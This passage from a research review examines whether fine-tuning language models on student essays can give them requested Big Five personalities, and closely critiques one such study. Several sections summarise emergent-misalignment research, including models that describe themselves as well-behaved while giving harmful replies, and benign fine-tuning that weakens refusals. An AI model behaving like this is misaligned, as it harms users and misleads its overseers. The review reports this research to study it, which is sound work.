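The correlations are higher when people write about their own personalities. For *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2023) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and describe their personality in 75 to 150 words. They kept 404 descriptions after discarding careless answers.

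They put each description in front of the questionnaire and let BERT or GPT-2 complete it, without training either model on these texts. A statement such as "I am the life of the party" became a sentence with a gap, and the model's answer was the most probable of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always". If the description affected the answers in the right way, the model's scores would resemble the writer's.

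The models' scores partly matched the writers' own, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.48 depending on the model and how the researchers filtered the data. Some filters removed outliers, which tends to raise a correlation, but GPT-2 also reached 0.48 with a 100-word minimum as the filter. By the formula, a correlation of 0.48 corresponds to 66% accuracy on a high-or-low label.

About half of the participants first read a summary of the Big Five and were told to write with it in mind, without naming the traits. The others were only asked for a description. The correlations were about the same for both groups, so people don't need to know the theory to write something informative.

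But they do need to write about the right subject. One participant who had seen no summary mentioned being "sometimes shy around people who I don't know well" and having to come up with new ideas at work. The questionnaire includes the statements "I am quiet around strangers" and "I am full of ideas". A description like this nearly answers the questionnaire, so a model can recover the scores without inferring much from style. The overlap is even less surprising because participants wrote their descriptions immediately after answering the 50 questions, according to the survey instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (Caron and Srivastava, 2022).

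The description and the questionnaire are also both self-reports. Someone who wrongly believes they are organised will say so in both, and the mistake will make the two agree. In an essay about a night out, the trait can only show incidentally.

### Would longer or more revealing text help?

The table puts the main results side by side. The last column comes from the conversion formula.

| Text | Reader | Correlation with self-report | Accuracy on a high-or-low label |
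|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (neuroticism) | Word-count program | 0.24 | 58% |
| Facebook posts (average of five traits) | GPT models | 0.29 | 59% |
| Student essays (openness) | Word-count program | 0.33 | 61% |
| Descriptions of one's own personality | GPT-2 | Up to 0.48 | Up to 66% |

Technical prose probably shows less personality than any of these. The words that reveal students' personalities include "I", swear words and words for negative emotions, and editors remove most of them from a court opinion or a biomedical paper. A scientific paper might also look introverted whoever wrote it, because its style is formal. Mairesse and colleagues describe a measure of formality that adds up nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and subtracts pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Introverts tend to score higher on it, but people also become more formal when they have a large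 audience or one that can't reply.

More text from each writer should help somewhat, because a bad mood or an approaching exam affects a single essay but averages out over many. But the correlation with the trait can't rise above r/√c, however many essays a student writes, where c is the correlation between the cues in two essays by the same student. If r is 0.33 and c is 0.5 (a guess, for illustration), the limit is 0.47, which is 65% accuracy. Twenty essays from different weeks would get closer to this limit than one very long essay, since a long essay mostly repeats the same mood and topic.

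A text's subject seems to matter more than its length. The self-descriptions were less than a fifth as long as the average student essay but gave higher correlations. The recorded conversations were longer than the essays, at about 1,015 words per person, but the programs could not predict self-ratings from them at all.

That favours the other remedy, giving people situations designed to bring out a trait, like the competition questions behind Karra and colleagues' training data. Mairesse and colleagues review supporting research, which found that introverts and extraverts are easier to tell apart when a task is complex and makes people anxious.

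The drawback is that people can tell what such a question is meant to measure. They may write what they would like to do, or what would impress the reader, and their answers would then agree with their questionnaires for the same reason that self-descriptions do. A model trained on those answers might get better at describing an extravert without acting any more like one. Scenario answers are also scarce, while essays, posts and books are abundant because nobody had to design a test to get them.

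## Why might training on ordinary text change a model's traits, and when should it not?

Student essays contain faint signs of their writers' personalities, but they don't show a model how to fill in a questionnaire. The writers' personalities can affect the model's trait scores only if what the model learns about writing also changes how it answers questions.

### What next-word training aims for

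For each word in a text, the training program calculates a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the human actually wrote. A probability of 50% costs 0.69 and a probability of 1% costs 4.61. The loss is the total penalty for a text, averaged over the texts that the writers produce. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives it as

L(Q) = −E[ Σ log Q(next word | earlier words) ]

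Here Q stands for the model's probabilities, and E is the average over texts from P, the distribution of the training text. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) splits the loss into two parts:

L(Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(text) × log[P(text)/Q(text)]

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the writing is, and training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the best possible model reproduces the distribution of the training text exactly. Real models only approximate that distribution, as *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) points out, because data, model capacity and the training procedure are limited.

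A model trained only to predict the text has to keep some probability for every kind of writer in the corpus, rather than imitate only the most typical one. This is because the penalty for a word an unusual writer uses grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) calls this behaviour of the loss "mode-covering".

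### Many writers in one corpus

Suppose that a share h of the texts comes from people who score high on a trait and the rest from people who score low. The distribution of the whole corpus is then a mixture:

P(text) = h × P_high(text) + (1 − h) × P_low(text)

A model that fits this corpus perfectly writes like a high scorer in a fraction h of the texts it produces. If h is one half, training doesn't push the model towards either end of the trait, but it can still pull it towards the middle. For example, a model that initially wrote like a highly agreeable person nine times out of ten would end up doing so half the time.

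The median split divides the Texas student essays almost evenly on each trait. In the set that Rajput and colleagues used, 1,233 essays are labeled high in neuroticism and 1,234 low. The least even split is for agreeableness, with 53% labeled high. Training a model on all the essays without labels should therefore make it write more like a Texas student, but not like an especially neurotic or calm one.

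Training on unlabeled text shifts a model's traits only if the writers differ in those traits from the writers the model has already learned from. Selecting writers for a trait creates this difference on purpose. Unselected text can create it by accident, if the people who write on some subject or forum differ in this way. If the text is labeled by the writer's trait level, the model can learn a separate distribution for each label. Even a balanced corpus can then teach it how high and low scorers differ, although its writing without a label should still reflect the mixture.

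Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea of a mixture on a toy encyclopedia. One third of its imaginary authors believed one set of statements, one third believed another set, and the rest believed everything, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels showing who wrote what. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third, so the network had reproduced the mix of authors.

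The network had also learned to distinguish the types of author. A simple classifier could identify the type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote like that type 89% of the time. It had no consistent beliefs across articles, but it could keep to one author's beliefs within an article.

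Personality is a harder case because extraverted and introverted students mostly use the same words, at slightly different rates, whereas the toy authors disagreed about plain statements.

### From imitating writers to answering questions

The training loss determines the best predictions only for text like the training text. Predicting how a model trained on essays will answer a personality questionnaire item, such as "I am the life of the party" with five response options, also requires a theory of how the model generalises.

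One theory starts from Andreas's result. If a model infers what sort of person is writing and predicts accordingly, its answer to a prompt is an average over possible writers w:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(w | prompt) × P(answer | w, prompt)

Training a model on extraverts' essays might increase the weight it gives to extraverted writers in general. The model would then give more extraverted answers to a questionnaire that was not in its training data.

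*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read. Each training example is evidence about this character, so training on a rude reply raises the weight of hypotheses in which the Assistant is rude. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a model that learned to use archaic bird names also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the US has 38 states. They also cite research that found representations of characters inside models. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains.

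A small calculation shows how weak cues could add up. Suppose that 12% of high scorers' sentences complain about something, compared with 10% of low scorers'. Each complaint multiplies the odds that the writer is a high scorer by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2. Ten independent complaints turn even odds into

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 to 1

or a probability of 86%. But this counts only the complaints. A high scorer needs about 83 sentences to produce ten of them, and each of the other 73 multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.90, which is slightly less than 1. Together, all 83 sentences raise the odds to only about 1.2 to 1. Reaching 6 to 1 takes about 870 sentences, or roughly 20 student essays at 18 words per sentence. Real sentences would take longer still, because a student who complains once about a roommate is likely to do it again.

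A corpus of a thousand essays by high scorers is long enough for this. In a balanced corpus, by contrast, 11% of the sentences are complaints. The complaints raise the odds and the other sentences lower them by almost the same amount in total, so after 870 sentences the odds are about 1.05 to 1.

Training changes weights to reduce the loss and doesn't literally calculate these odds. Marks and colleagues claim only that the result can be viewed as an update on evidence. Still, the calculation shows that faint cues alone are not a reason to expect no effect from a large, skewed corpus.

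The theory also implies a limit on the effect. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the upper half scores about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the average person in the lower half. The figures from Salecha and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points among people. A model that answered exactly like the average high scorer would therefore differ from one that answered like the average low scorer by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, far less than the 3.4 points that Li and colleagues got from a one-line instruction. Keeping only the most extreme writers would raise the limit but leave a smaller corpus.

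Scoring can miss a shift this small. Suppose training lowers the probability of "agree" from 60% to 52% and raises that of "neutral" from 30% to 38%. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero, as Rajput and colleagues did, records "agree" both before and after training. Comparing the probabilities of the options would reveal the change.

### What a pair of essays teaches

DPO works with differences between texts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss as

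L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ) ]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text after the prompt, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to the same text. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model being trained has to stay to the copy.

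When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ is one half and the loss is 0.69. The training steps are largest for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and they shrink as it learns the ranking. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so if both essays sound like a first-year student, the pair doesn't train the model to sound more or less like one.

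This should help to isolate personality from everything else that students have in common, but only if the two essays differ in personality. In Rajput and colleagues' pairs, the rejected essay could have any of the 31 profiles other than the chosen one, and 16 of those have the opposite level of any given trait. If all 31 are equally common, the essays differ on extraversion in

16/31 ≈ 52%

of pairs. The other 48% contain no information about extraversion. The researchers chose this design over exact opposites so that the model could also learn finer distinctions, such as between two people who differ on a single trait. But only 5 of the 31 profiles differ on just one trait. The average pair differs on 2.6, with nothing to show which trait is responsible for which difference in the writing.

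Even the informative pairs are noisy. For a word category with a correlation of 0.20 with the trait, the strongest in the student essays, a random high scorer's essay uses the category more than a random low scorer's only about 59% of the time. Out of every 31 pairs, the high scorer's essay uses it more in about nine and the low scorer's does in about seven, while the other fifteen are uninformative. The essays in a pair also differ in subject and in hundreds of other details, and a model can reduce the loss by learning those instead.

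The pairs also depend entirely on the label. The rejected essays come from the same collection as the chosen ones, so an average essay is rejected as often as it is chosen. Without a profile in the prompt, the pushes toward and away from it would roughly cancel out. Li and colleagues' pairs of opposite replies avoid most of these problems because the two replies differ in one trait and little else.

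### Why the questionnaire may not change

A model can learn to write like an anxious student and still answer questions like a polite assistant, because the weights in the formula for an average over writers depend on the prompt. An essay that opens with a complaint about homework was probably written by a student, while a numbered scale in a chat window suggests that the assistant the developer trained should answer. Training on essays might change the weights only for prompts that look like the start of an essay.

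The persona selection model gives a reason to expect that training on raw documents won't change an assistant's traits. A reply in a conversation is evidence about the Assistant because the Assistant is speaking, whereas a student essay with no conversation around it is evidence about students. Marks and colleagues describe documents that did change how an assistant behaves, but those documents contained statements about the assistant, such as that it responds in German.

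A model's behavior can also change without its self-description changing, so a questionnaire can miss the change. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained six copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different set of harmful answers. They asked each copy whether it more closely resembled a well-behaved AI system or a harmful one. The copies trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the harmful description in at least 96% of trials. The copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the well-behaved one every time. Yet when given ten attempts at each test question, these three gave at least one harmful reply to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

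How strongly a model learns a trait in its original setting seems to matter for how far it spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rates in the two subjects followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

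The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a and b are constants for each pair of subjects. The rule fitted well for all 14 pairs. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so weaker learning meant weaker transfer. If essays behave the same way, a trait that barely shows in a model's own essays is unlikely to show strongly elsewhere. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained on answers that displayed the trait openly, and they measured transfer from one set of questions to another. Going from essays to a five-point scale is a bigger change, and we can't infer a and b for it from their results.

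A label in the training prompt can make the gap wider. Several recent experiments have used such labels on purpose to keep bad behaviour from spreading. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved normally under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back. An evil reply to a request for evil reveals little about the character who gives it. Likewise, if the prompt asks for an essay by an anxious person, an anxious essay is evidence that the writer follows instructions, not that the writer is anxious.

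Features of the text that the label doesn't explain may still spread to ordinary prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on documents about an invented mode in which AI systems may misbehave, then on risky advice with prompts that placed it in that mode. Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. When the advice was in German or Shakespearean English, however, that style carried over to ordinary prompts. A model trained on labelled student essays might likewise write like a student in general but show the requested personality only when asked to.

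### Could the training just be wearing off?

Companies train their chatbots to be helpful, polite and even-tempered, which probably contributes to the flattering scores many of them get on personality questionnaires. If further training weakens the effects of that earlier training, agreeableness might fall and neuroticism might rise whatever the new text contains. A researcher who trained a model on gloomy novels could easily mistake this change for an effect of the novels' gloomy content.

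There is good evidence that training on harmless text can change a model's traits. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on common, harmless datasets made models less safe, though harmful datasets had a larger effect. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues theorise that a model tends to drift back towards its pretraining because it learned from far more text then than in the later training that shaped its behaviour. They call this tendency "elasticity" and found that it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

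Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this drift. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code left its models' rate of bad behaviour about the same. Those models had seen material about well- or badly behaved AI during pretraining, so reverting to their pretrained behaviour would have had a different effect than in an ordinary chatbot. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models, also found that some harmless training weakens refusals and some does not. Where refusals did weaken, the models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests, so the models had kept the knowledge behind refusing even though they had lost the habit.

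Training can also make a model worse at playing any character consistently. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4o fill in the 44-item Big Five Inventory as each of 100 characters, answering each item ten times. After fine-tuning on secure, harmless code, the model's consistency across repeated answers fell by 57%, so the typical spread more than doubled, but the differences between characters hardly changed. After fine-tuning on insecure code, consistency fell by 77%, and the share of answers at the ends of the scale rose from 30% to 60%.

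### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, and a study can test several of them with the same essays.

| Experiment | Training reweights writers | Model learns a style for essays only | Earlier assistant training weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one copy on high scorers' essays and another on low scorers' | Questionnaire scores move apart | Essays differ, but scores don't | Both copies' scores move the same way |
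| Train on a balanced mix without labels | Extreme scores move towards the writers' average | Scores stay the same | Scores move towards those of the model before assistant training |
| Label every essay, then test without a label | Scores hardly move | Scores stay the same | Scores move anyway |
| Start from a model without assistant training | High and low copies still differ | Only essays differ | No shift, since there is nothing to weaken |

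Comparing two fine-tuned copies of a model is the most useful test, because any general effect of fine-tuning happens to both. Training on a balanced mix is much less informative because most pretraining text is also by ordinary people. A model may become less agreeable than a chatbot either by drifting back towards its pretraining or by learning from average students. Starting with a model that has had no assistant training removes this problem, but such models mostly fail the questionnaires, so a researcher would have to rate their free writing instead.

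*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) suggests another test. If a model treats training text as evidence about a character, the same number of examples should have a broader effect when they cover several subjects, because the character is then all they have in common. If broad changes are only a side effect of learning a narrow task, spreading the examples across subjects should weaken the broad changes. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad advice among four subjects and got more broad misbehaviour, and more than combining the separate weight changes could explain.

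Other results from the same 14-billion-weight model are less clear-cut. Insecure code should be weaker evidence of malice when it has an educational purpose. But models trained on such code gave misaligned answers at least as often as models trained on the same code without that purpose (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%). At the first training step, ordinary chat also pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. Both effects could occur in one model, and with traits as faint as those in student essays, the general disturbance from training may well be the larger. To run Nadaf's test on personality, a team would compare the effects of training on a thousand essays by extraverts about college life and a thousand by extraverts on many subjects, then repeat the comparison with introverts' essays to measure the disturbance.

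## Can a model fine-tuned on personal essays take on a requested personality?

Rajput and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, presented at the LREC conference in May 2026. They trained five models to write essays as people with particular trait profiles, then had each model answer the IPIP-NEO personality questionnaire as each of the 32 profiles. No model matched more than three. The researchers conclude that unguided essays lack the cues a model needs to express a personality faithfully. But the models had failed the same test before they were trained on the essays, so the result doesn't clearly show that the essays are at fault.

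### How the experiment worked

The models were Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-7B from Google, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and GPT-3.5. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) OpenAI's moderation system rejected about 300 essays when the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, so the team left them out for every model and trained on the remaining 1,652.

In supervised fine-tuning, each prompt was a request for an essay by a person "positive" or "negative" in each of the five traits, and the reply was an essay by a student with that profile. The DPO and ORPO prompts were similar, but the team didn't use either method on GPT-3.5.

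In a second version of the training, the prompt also contained questionnaire answers. The team split the IPIP-NEO statements roughly in half and kept one half for the test. For each essay, they made up two sets of answers to the other half, an ideal set for the student's profile and a random set whose averages fitted it. They hoped the model would learn how labels, answers and essays are related. However, in the prompts shown in the appendix, the essay is still the reply, so the model practises writing essays from answers rather than producing answers, as the test requires.

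In the test, each prompt named the profile again and presented one statement, which the model rated from 1 to 5. A trait counted as high if its average was above 3. Between 6% and 10% of replies didn't follow the required format, and the team ignored them.

### Three out of 32 at best

The table gives the number of profiles, out of 32, for which all five traits came out as requested.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SFT with answers | DPO with answers | ORPO with answers |
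|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 | – | – |

Blind guessing would average one match per condition, or about 26 across the 26 fine-tuned conditions, which produced 31 matches in 832 attempts. The best score was three matches, from a model with no essay training. Guessing would score three or more about 8% of the time, so a score of three is unsurprising among the table's 31 entries.

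The team also tested whether safety training was affecting the results, since a model trained to be polite might not play a disagreeable person well. They repeated the experiment with "uncensored" versions of three of the models, which other developers had altered to remove the safety training. These also did no better than three out of 32. After fine-tuning, they made 28 matches in 576 attempts, compared with 20 for the ordinary versions and 18 for guessing.

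Sixteen of those 28 came from the uncensored Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports two different results for the untuned version of this model, one match in one place and three in another. The test prompts may have differed, or one number may be a mistake. The difference of two matches is as large as any that training produced in the study.

### What an exact match can tell us

If errors are independent, a model that is right on 70% of traits gets the full profile only 17% of the time. But errors need not be independent. A model might follow the request perfectly for some traits and give the others the same level every time, regardless of the request. The table compares the two cases.

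| Average accuracy per trait | Expected matches, independent errors | Matches if the model follows some traits and ignores the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1 (follows none) |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2 (follows one) |
| 70% | 5.4 | 4 (follows two) |
| 80% | 10.5 | 8 (follows three) |

A model that completely ignores the request always gives the same profile. That profile is one of the 32, so the model always scores exactly one. Some of the tested models may have been doing this. Of the 26 fine-tuned conditions, fifteen scored exactly one and three scored zero, whereas random guessing would produce about ten scores of one and nine of zero. This is weak evidence, because the conditions share the same few starting models and their scores probably aren't independent.

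Chat models have a default personality profile. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several questionnaires to five models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that they tended to score highest on agreeableness and lowest on neuroticism.

Rajput and colleagues say that their accuracy on single traits was close to the roughly 60–80% they cite from earlier studies. If the errors had been independent, accuracies in that range would have produced 65 to 273 matches across the fine-tuned conditions, but there were 31. So either the accuracy was lower in most conditions or the errors were not independent.

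They could have been related if, for example, the model didn't distinguish between the five traits and responded only to whether the prompt contained more "positives" or more "negatives". Such a model would score high on every trait if there were more positives and low on every trait otherwise. Averaged over the 32 profiles, it would get 69% of the traits right, but it would fully match only two profiles, the one with five positives and the one with five negatives.

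That model supports the researchers' main methodological objection, that earlier work declared success trait by trait even though the Big Five describe a person with five scores together. It got a respectable-looking 69% although it had not learned what extraversion is, a failure that scoring the whole profile reveals. Users would also want the whole profile, since an anxious and careless model does not satisfy a request for an anxious but reliable character. People meet the standard of matching a whole profile in studies the researchers cite, where those who retook the IPIP-NEO got very similar profiles.

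Exact match throws away too much information to be the only measure, though. A model that gets four traits right every time scores the same as one that gets none right. Exact match is also poor at detecting small effects. If errors are independent, a model that is right on 80% of traits would score three or less only 0.2% of the time, so the results do rule out that level of accuracy. But a model that is right on 60% would score three or less about three-quarters of the time. Pooling the conditions helps, but a breakdown by trait would help more. The paper charts accuracy on each trait for one fine-tuned model, GPT-3.5, to show the effect of temperature, but has no such breakdown for the conditions in the main table.

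### Could any model have passed?

The test prompt specified which profile the untuned models should play, but they still failed. No condition produced a success on the test, so the experiment lacks a working positive control. A low score after training might therefore be due to the essays, the training or the test itself.

Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) had more success with simple instructions. In *FATE-5*, they put five trait scores between 0 and 100 into the prompt of three untuned models, then gave the models two questionnaires. When they moved one requested score from 0 to 100 and kept the other four at 50, Llama-3-8B's score for that trait correlated with the requested score at 0.78 or 0.93, depending on how they worded the questions. For Gemma-2-9B, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.86. Both models are closely related to models that Rajput and colleagues tested. When two copies of Llama-3-8B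 with different requested profiles talked to each other, human readers correctly picked the one with more of a given trait 73% of the time.

Full profiles were harder. With 25 random profiles, the prompted models' typical error was between 18 and 25 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 29 for always answering 50.

GPT-3.5 can also follow such instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) assigned it high or low levels of Big Five traits and found that it clearly distinguished high from low on every trait. But *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) tested several models on the 44-item BFI, with instructions to simulate a high or low level of a trait, and found that none was consistent across all five traits. The GPT models separated high from low extraversion, for example, while Mixtral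 did better on agreeableness and neuroticism.

So the untuned models may have failed partly because they couldn't take on the requested personalities. Playing five traits at once is harder than playing one, and most of the models were small. But GPT-3.5 should probably have matched more than one of the 32 profiles, and several features of the test could have lowered its score.

The answers could have been scored in the wrong direction. For the main results, the team used a prompt from the study by Gupta and colleagues in which 1 means "very much like me" and 5 means "not like me at all". Most scoring programs use the reverse order, so the answers must be flipped before scoring. The appendix lists the cut-off of 3 and other settings, but not whether the program flipped the answers. If it didn't, a model that followed every request perfectly would get the opposite profile each time and score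 zero. The reported accuracy on single traits is evidence against this error, which would have pushed that accuracy below 50%.

Even with correct scoring, the models may have lost track of the direction, as ChatGPT seems to have done in one of the formats that Gupta and colleagues tested. When ChatGPT was given the prompt that the Luxembourg team later adopted, with no requested profile, its five trait scores were all only slightly above 3. When scores are this close to the cut-off, small, irrelevant changes can switch a trait from high to low.

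The training prompts with questionnaire answers have the same ambiguity. In the printed example, "Accept people as they are" has a score of 1 and "Am annoyed by others' mistakes" has a score of 5. This person is extremely agreeable if 1 means agreement, but extremely disagreeable if 5 does. The prompt doesn't define the scale, so the model would have to infer it from the trait labels.

The labels also give little detail. "Positive in neuroticism" is an odd phrase, and a model might reasonably take "positive" to mean calm. A prompt that described the person as anxious and easily upset would have been a fairer test of whether the model could take on that personality.

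It is also unclear whether the models wrote an essay as the requested person before answering the questions. According to the main text, each fine-tuned model did, and the researchers argue that this step is essential. But the appendix lists it as an option that is off by default, without specifying whether it was on for the reported runs. If it was off, the training essays could affect the answers only through the model's weights.

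### Was there enough training?

The appendix raises a further doubt, about the strength of the supervised fine-tuning. A training program usually starts with a warm-up, during which it gradually raises the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. The main text says that the warm-up took up 10% of the run. The appendix gives it as 500 steps. With 1,652 essays, three passes and eight essays per step, the whole run lasted only about

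1,652 × 3 / 8 ≈ 620 steps

so the training would have reached full strength when it was four-fifths over.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the learning rate climbs steadily from zero during the warm-up and then falls back towards zero, so its average is about half the maximum however long the warm-up lasts. Under either description, the training amounts to roughly 310 steps at the maximum rate. That maximum, 0.00001, is a more plausible problem, because people often run LoRA at ten or more times that rate.

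Still, weak training can't be the whole explanation. The fine-tuned models' answers became noticeably less spread out, so the training did change them. The DPO and ORPO runs were longer, at about 2,100 steps without the questionnaire answers and 4,200 with them, and adjusted more parts of the model, yet they matched fewer profiles than supervised fine-tuning did. LoRA can also change this kind of score in one of the same models. *Persona cartography charting language model personality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B to be high or low in one named trait, after which the model acted and described itself accordingly. But the training data in that work was designed to produce that result.

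The team trained each configuration once. *Can Large Language Models Mimic Human Personality?*, a page by LuxProvide, which runs the supercomputer the team used, mentions many repeat runs to explore settings such as the learning rate. The paper doesn't report how much the number of matches varied between such runs, so differences of one or two matches between methods mean very little.

### Did the answers become steadier?

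The study did find that fine-tuning made questionnaire answers about 15–33% less variable. The researchers take this to mean that fine-tuned models answer questionnaires more reliably. They gave each model the questionnaire in three formats, with numbers, words or letters as answers. The table shows the range of standard deviations across those formats.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | SFT with answers |
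|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65–1.88 | 1.40–1.44 | 1.30–1.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78–1.91 | 1.28–1.46 | 1.28–1.40 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.62–1.76 | 1.32–1.38 | 1.19–1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.52–1.81 | 1.23–1.30 | 1.21–1.32 |

The researchers call these figures variances in the caption but standard deviations in the text. If they are variances, the standard deviations fell by only about 8–18%. The researchers say the fall occurred in all five models and with preference-based training (DPO and ORPO), but they give no figures for Llama-3.1-8B or for those methods.

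More importantly, the team calculated the spread over the 32 profiles, according to the caption. Half of those profiles call for a model to agree with "I am the life of the party", and half call for it to disagree.

| Answers across the 32 profiles | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 5 for every extravert, 1 for every introvert | 2.00 |
| A number at random | 1.41 |
| 4 for every extravert, 2 for every introvert | 1.00 |
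| 4 for everyone | 0 |

A model that fully adopts all 32 requested personalities has the largest possible spread, and a model that ignores the request has none. A smaller spread could therefore mean that the model has become less responsive to the request, that it still follows the request but answers more moderately, or that it has stopped picking extreme options that the request didn't call for. The match counts are inconsistent with the untuned models following their instructions well, so some of their spread must have come from something else. After fine-tuning, the spreads are close to 1.41, the value for random answers, but many other answer patterns would give the same value.

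The paper also charts the spread of GPT-3.5's answers when it played a single profile, high in all five traits. Even there, less spread isn't necessarily better. A model that plays this profile well should agree with ordinary statements and disagree with reverse-keyed ones, so its answers should vary a lot unless the researchers reverse-score the answers to reverse-keyed statements before measuring the spread.

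A test of whether a model has become steadier would keep the profile and the statement the same, change only the format, and measure how much the answer moves. Similar standard deviations in all three formats aren't enough, because a model that reversed the scale in one format, giving 5 instead of 1 and 4 instead of 2, would still have the same standard deviation. Yet Rajput and colleagues relied on this comparison when they decided that the format hardly mattered after fine-tuning and used only the numbered format to count matches.

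### Do the essays lack the cues?

The signs of personality in the essays are faint, so the researchers' explanation for the low scores is plausible on its face. But the training data was labelled by trait, so the model only had to interpret "positive in extraversion" correctly and answer accordingly, not infer from the essays who was extraverted. Uninformative essays could explain why the training didn't help, but not why models that had never seen the essays also failed.

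Cho and colleagues used training text with much stronger personality cues than personal essays. About 30,000 of their 46,000 examples came from BIG5-CHAT, whose speakers display their traits openly. The rest were Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores. They used these examples to train two existing methods. Each adds a small trained component to an unchanged model and feeds it the five requested scores. On the questionnaires, the methods' typical error was between 27 and 40 points, which is about as bad as, or worse than, always answering 50. So a model can fail to reproduce a profile on a questionnaire even when its training text contains strong cues.

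The researchers' own method succeeded by adding practice at answering questionnaires. They worked out how a person with a given profile would answer two questionnaires and trained the model to give those answers. On two other questionnaires, the model's error dropped to between 9 and 12 points, and its scores correlated with the requested ones at 0.97 or higher. Without this practice, the model also stopped showing its traits in conversation. AI judges who had to pick the speaker with more of a trait were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance, instead of 75%.

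In the questionnaire condition, the Luxembourg team had the answers in the training data but used them as part of the prompt. Training the models to give those answers might have produced much higher scores. But that would have shown that a model can learn to fill in a questionnaire from completed examples, which isn't the same as acquiring a personality from essays.

The paper's two case studies don't settle the question either. One is about the Austin student, and in the other, a student complains about a boring calculus class, hopes for no homework and plans to email a friend. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 got four of this second student's traits right but predicted low conscientiousness, although the student's questionnaire score was in the high half. The researchers think the complaints hid signs of planning.

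In both cases, the model was inferring a writer's personality from an essay, whereas the main experiment asked it to take on a personality. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. The explanations are also guesses made after seeing the correct label. If this student scored only just above the class median, the essay might contain no sign of conscientiousness for the model to miss.

A later study used the same essay collection but a different method, and it gives better support to the researchers' view. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) summarised each writer as a list of 128 numbers, learned from the person's own text without trait labels. They fed these numbers to an otherwise unchanged Qwen model with three billion weights and asked it everyday questions, such as how it would react to a cancelled plan. A program trained on human writing then estimated the writer's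 traits from the model's replies.

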